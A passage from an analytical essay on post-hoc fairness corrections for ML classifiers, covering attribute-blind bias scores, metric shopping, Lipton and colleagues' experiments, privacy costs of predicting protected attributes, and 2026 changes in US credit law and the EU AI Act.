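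The procedure, rather than anyone at the college, selected equal opportunity. For each attribute, it tried demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and kept the most accurate result that met the limit on any of them. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) uses the term "inter-metric fairness hacking" for searching among metrics until one makes a system look fair. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* similarly criticizes auditors who pick metrics that their clients can pass. McConvey and colleagues had no product to defend, and they published all the error rates. If a college ran the same procedure and reported only the criterion it had met, the search among metrics would be much harder to detect.

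### "Fairness theatre"

McConvey and colleagues call their main finding fairness theatre, meaning that the numbers on the dashboard converge while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse. They blame this on purchasing contracts rather than deliberate deception, because the contracts let a college adjust a model's outputs but not its inputs, definition of success or training data. They consider the MBS result for gender the clearest example of fairness theatre, which they distinguish from corrections that change almost nothing.

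They are right about that result. The true positive rates became almost identical, and in every group the model missed far more of the students who would not finish. How much this matters to those students depends on whether the advisers' help works. McConvey and colleagues note limited evidence that it reduces dropout, and the experiment doesn't measure whether it does.

Much less of it is evidence against MBS as published. The residency result probably comes from searching in the wrong direction. In the gender result, most of the damage comes from estimating the group from the risk score alone. The bias score in the appendix also differs from the one for equal opportunity. It leaves out the predicted outcome and the division by group size, and it compares only two groups, although the data have three genders and four age categories. Chen and colleagues' theorem can handle three groups by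 treating each pair as a separate gap with its own score. McConvey and colleagues excluded a seventh method, xOrder, partly because it is defined for only two groups, so keeping MBS in this form was a little inconsistent.

Two of the problems would remain in a faithful version. Chen and colleagues offer equal opportunity as a criterion, but users of their method get no warning that it ignores false positives. The method also enforces its tolerance on every group it is given, however small. Their guarantee assumes that every group is of significant size, but finishers of unknown gender make up about 0.04% of these students.

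The study is a fairer test for a buyer who has only the supplier's score. A correction based only on that score can't distinguish between two students who share it, so a better formula for the bias score would help only a little. Such a buyer would need other information about its students before MBS could work as designed.

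## Whether predicting group membership is treatment by group

Many developers choose attribute-blind correction because they hope it avoids treating people differently by race or sex. Franks and Miroshnikov, who work at a US lender, list blindness first among the properties a correction needs, since the law may prohibit using a protected attribute to make decisions. The argument for it has three premises:

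1. The finished rule never receives anyone's recorded group.
2. A rule that never receives the group doesn't treat people according to it.
3. What is wrong with group thresholds is that they treat people according to their group.

If all three are true, the objection to group thresholds doesn't apply to bias scores. Bias scores do keep recorded groups out of the finished rule, but it is much less clear that this stops the rule from treating people by group.

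### Equal risks, different thresholds

With personal thresholds, two applicants who are equally likely to repay can get different decisions solely because of their predicted group. In the earlier example with t = 10, an applicant with a 20% chance of being in group 0 needs a 44% chance of repaying to get a loan, and one with an 80% chance of being in group 0 needs 56%. If both have a 48% chance of repaying, the first gets a loan and the second doesn't.

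Even if every classifier uses inputs related to group, such as income, an ordinary classifier uses them because they help to predict repayment. The correction also uses inputs because they help to predict the group, so an input that carries no information about repayment can still determine who gets a loan.

As the attribute predictor improves, the personal thresholds move towards the two group thresholds, 0.40 and 0.60. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the general point that if a function g can determine the group from the inputs, so that A = g(X), then f(X, g(X)) can replace any rule f(X, A). The new rule makes the same decisions without receiving the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues consider it no less legally suspect than the original.

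They also came close to inventing the bias score. In one experiment, they use each person's true group to rank decisions by how much reversing each one would reduce the gap, divided by the accuracy lost. When the aim is equal approval rates, this score is the bias score for known groups, apart from a constant factor. Chen and colleagues replace the true group with its probability.

A classifier that doesn't see group membership gives two people with identical inputs the same decision whatever their groups, apart from random tie-breaking. Group thresholds don't guarantee this. The guarantee matters to someone who objects to using a recorded racial category to decide who gets a loan, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to holding equally creditworthy people to different standards.

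### Hair length and hiring

The strongest objection is that an attribute-blind rule helps people who resemble the disadvantaged group, and some members of that group don't resemble it. Ana, for example, belongs to group 1, which has the lower approval rate. She has a 55% chance of repaying, but her application looks typical of group 0, and the predictor gives her an 80% chance of being in that group. Ben belongs to group 0, has a 45% chance of repaying and looks typical of group 1. The base classifier approves Ana and refuses Ben, but the correction, with the thresholds above, reverses both decisions. Thresholds based on actual group membership, 0.40 for group 1 and 0.60 for group 0, would have left both decisions unchanged.

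Lipton and colleagues demonstrate this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past employers hired on work experience alone. Women have 5 years of it on average and men have 11, so employers hired far more men. Women also have longer hair, which had no effect on hiring. (The published formulas give longer hair and more experience to the same group, which must be a slip.)

They then applied the method of Zafar and colleagues, which uses the group during training but not afterwards. It raised women's hiring rate to about 105% of men's by favouring long hair. Several long-haired men with too little experience gained jobs, while several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got before. Under the formula that generated the data, a candidate with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance of being hired.

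Zafar and colleagues' method gives hair length the same weight for an outstanding candidate as for a borderline one. Unlike their method, a bias-score correction is applied post hoc. It reverses borderline decisions first, so it would usually spare the most qualified women. In this example, though, only candidates with between about 9 and 11 years of experience are near borderline, and there are too few of them to close the gap. A correction aiming for full parity would also have to reverse confident decisions, and could reject some of the same women.

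A second experiment used data on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues introduced a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs revealed little about gender. A model trained to predict gender from them ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

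Zafar and colleagues' method changed 43 students in the test data from admitted to rejected. Five of them were women, all with inputs more typical of men. The ratio of women's admission rate to men's rose from 71.4% to 77.6%, the most the method could achieve. Separate thresholds for men and women raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with accuracy less than 1% lower.

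The 77.6% ceiling is specific to that method, and MBS can aim for any tolerance. The harm to the five women is harder to dismiss. Most of the students who lost places were men, and only 12% were women, but these women lost their places because of a measure meant to help women.

Lipton and colleagues also warn that a developer can improve an attribute-blind correction by adding inputs that predict the group, even if they have nothing to do with the outcome. A lender using bias scores would therefore have a reason to add surname and postcode. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a rule can change people's incentives and amplify the injustice it is supposed to reduce. Suppose a hiring system estimates sex partly from degree subject. A woman with a degree in a male-dominated subject would face a higher threshold than an equally qualified woman with a degree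 more common among women, which would give women a reason to avoid male-dominated subjects.

### When the alternative is no correction

Lipton and colleagues compare attribute-blind rules with group thresholds and find that group thresholds do better. Many organisations can't use group thresholds, because they don't have the attribute or aren't allowed to use it. Elzayn, Black and colleagues note in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that companies and government agencies rarely hold individual records of race. These organisations may have to choose between an imperfect correction and no correction.

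An imperfect correction can still narrow the gap. If the predictor is well calibrated, 80 of every 100 people in Ana's position belong to group 0 and 20 to group 1, so refusing them all denies loans to four times as many people in group 0 as in group 1. This is a good argument for the correction at the level of groups, but it doesn't give Ana a reason to accept her refusal.

A lender can reverse only refusals, so that nobody loses a loan because of the correction. In the five-type example, the most accurate correction already does this, since it approves type d and changes nothing else. In other cases, the restriction would lower accuracy. A university with a fixed number of places can't adopt it, because it has to reject one student for every extra student it admits.

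Defenders can also point out that the system doesn't need to store the predicted probability or show it to anyone. It can discard the probability and the personal threshold once it has made the decision. This limits who sees the prediction, but the prediction still affects the decision and may make it harder to explain. US lenders must tell refused applicants which factors counted against them, and for Ana an honest answer would include the inputs that made her look like a member of group 0.

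### Guessing what people chose not to say

An applicant may leave the ethnicity question blank deliberately, but an attribute predictor produces an estimate anyway. Although the lender already had the data behind the estimate, its staff had no easy way to sort applicants by likely religion or find those who are probably ill until it built the predictor. They could now use the same predictor to exclude people. If the estimates leak, a wrong guess about someone's health or sexuality can be as damaging as a correct one.

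How serious this is depends on the attribute and on how much the inputs reveal. The admissions data reveal very little about any one student's gender. A photograph usually reveals a person's sex to anyone who looks at it, so predicting it reveals little more. Predicting an illness from spending records is far more intrusive. Privacy and fairness conflict here because a more accurate attribute predictor improves the correction but also reveals more about each person.

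Deleting the probabilities reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't answer the complaint that the lender estimated something the applicant had declined to disclose.

Organisations can protect individuals' privacy better when they only measure a gap between groups. Elzayn and colleagues describe a system that Meta agreed to build after the US government sued it over housing advertisements. The system uses surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate how advertisements reach different racial groups. It applies differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. The noise largely cancels out in a total over many people. But a personal threshold depends on one applicant's probability of belonging to a group, so enough noise to hide that probability would also make the decision erratic.

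### Set-up, decisions and testing

An organisation can use group information at three stages, and the objections don't apply equally to them.

| Stage | Whose group? | Can it change that person's decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the correction | People in the training and validation data | No, unless they apply again |
| Deciding about a new applicant | The applicant | Yes |
| Testing for gaps | Recent applicants | No, their decisions are already made |

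Setting up the correction normally requires recorded groups, although LinearPost can calculate its weights from predicted groups. Franks and Miroshnikov write that US credit law prohibits the direct use of protected attributes in training any model. But their method uses recorded groups during training to measure the gap, so they probably mean that the group can't be one of the model's inputs.

Testing for disparities can use recorded or predicted groups. The IRS doesn't collect race, for example, so researchers estimated it from names and addresses to compare audit rates, and the estimates did not affect who was audited. The researchers also matched some taxpayers to voter records that list race.

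Elzayn and colleagues test for a gap in positive decision rates between groups using predicted group probabilities and a small sample labelled with true groups. They estimate the gap in two ways. The first counts each person towards each group in proportion to the predicted probability, and the second measures how steeply the rate of positive decisions rises with that probability. The true gap lies between the two estimates if two correlations have the same sign: the correlation between the decision and the true group among people with the same predicted probability, and the correlation between the decision and the predicted probability among people in the same true group. The organisation can check this condition on the labelled sample. On voter records and COMPAS, the resulting range was up to 5.5 times narrower than with earlier methods.

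Bias scores also require predicting each new applicant's group at the moment of decision, when the argument from blindness is weakest and the legal risk is greatest.

### US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it disadvantaged one group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

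The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed the effects test. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The CFPB's main argument is that the credit law has no phrase referring to the effects of an action, unlike laws under which the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact, such as the Fair Housing Act with its phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents replied that the credit law's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects too, and that Congress's reports from 1976 endorsed the effects test.

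The rule therefore removes one reason for lenders to correct a gap. It also makes bias scores look riskier. Under a new official comment, neutral criteria can still be illegal if they are proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or used them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. An attribute predictor is a proxy by design, and the lender uses it to change how often each group gets loans. The comment has no exception for corrections that narrow a gap.

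A lender could argue that it intends to remove a bias from its model, and that this doesn't advantage anyone. The argument might succeed, because the CFPB lets the courts decide what evidence establishes discrimination. But the explanation that accompanies the rule weighs against it. The explanation criticizes disparate-impact liability for encouraging lenders to even out results by treating similar people differently according to race or sex, which fairly describes the personal threshold. A method without a separate attribute predictor, such as Franks and Miroshnikov's, isn't clearly safer, because the comment applies to any criteria that function as proxies.

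Setting different thresholds for different groups is even riskier. The CFPB states that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination.

The rule is less clear about testing. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may use predicted groups to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore doesn't explicitly permit such tests, but it doesn't prohibit them either. Regulation B's separate provision for self-tests is a firmer legal basis for them.

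Lenders may still need to test, because other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some states recognise them too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that New Jersey adopted detailed regulations in December 2025, which state officials say apply to automated lending tools. The association argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability in New Jersey is to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on this when Romero wrote in September. If the association is right, a mortgage lender there could face a state claim for leaving a racial gap and a federal claim for using predicted race to close it.

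Federal enforcement is moving away from disparate impact. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing such claims. But the CFPB rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a challenge on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), which Law360 reports is the second (*CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). If the plaintiffs win, the effects test could return, but the ban on intentional discrimination would apply to bias scores either way.

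### EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organisations from processing special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't among these categories, so a lender that predicts only an applicant's sex doesn't need an exception, although the rest of the GDPR still applies.

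The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows the use of special-category data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. This permission previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the article and extended the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates the change to 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, but organisations can use the permission before those duties apply.

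One condition is that the organisation cannot correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also limit reuse of the sensitive data, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

Setting up MBS could meet these conditions, because the lender can delete the recorded groups once it has chosen the threshold. But it will then need a new labelled sample each time it checks whether the gap has reopened.

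Decisions about new applicants are harder to fit within Article 4a, which allows such processing only "exceptionally". A lender that corrects for ethnicity has to estimate it for every applicant, for as long as the system runs. The article doesn't specify whether a predicted ethnicity counts as special-category data, or whether adjusting individual decisions counts as correcting bias. A cautious lender would assume the prediction counts, and get legal advice before assuming the permission covers its decisions. The EU's data protection authorities are likely to read the permission narrowly. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 they asked for a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

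Article 4a also covers only the use of data. Even where it permits a lender to estimate an applicant's ethnicity, EU and national anti-discrimination laws govern whether the lender may approve or refuse a loan because of it.
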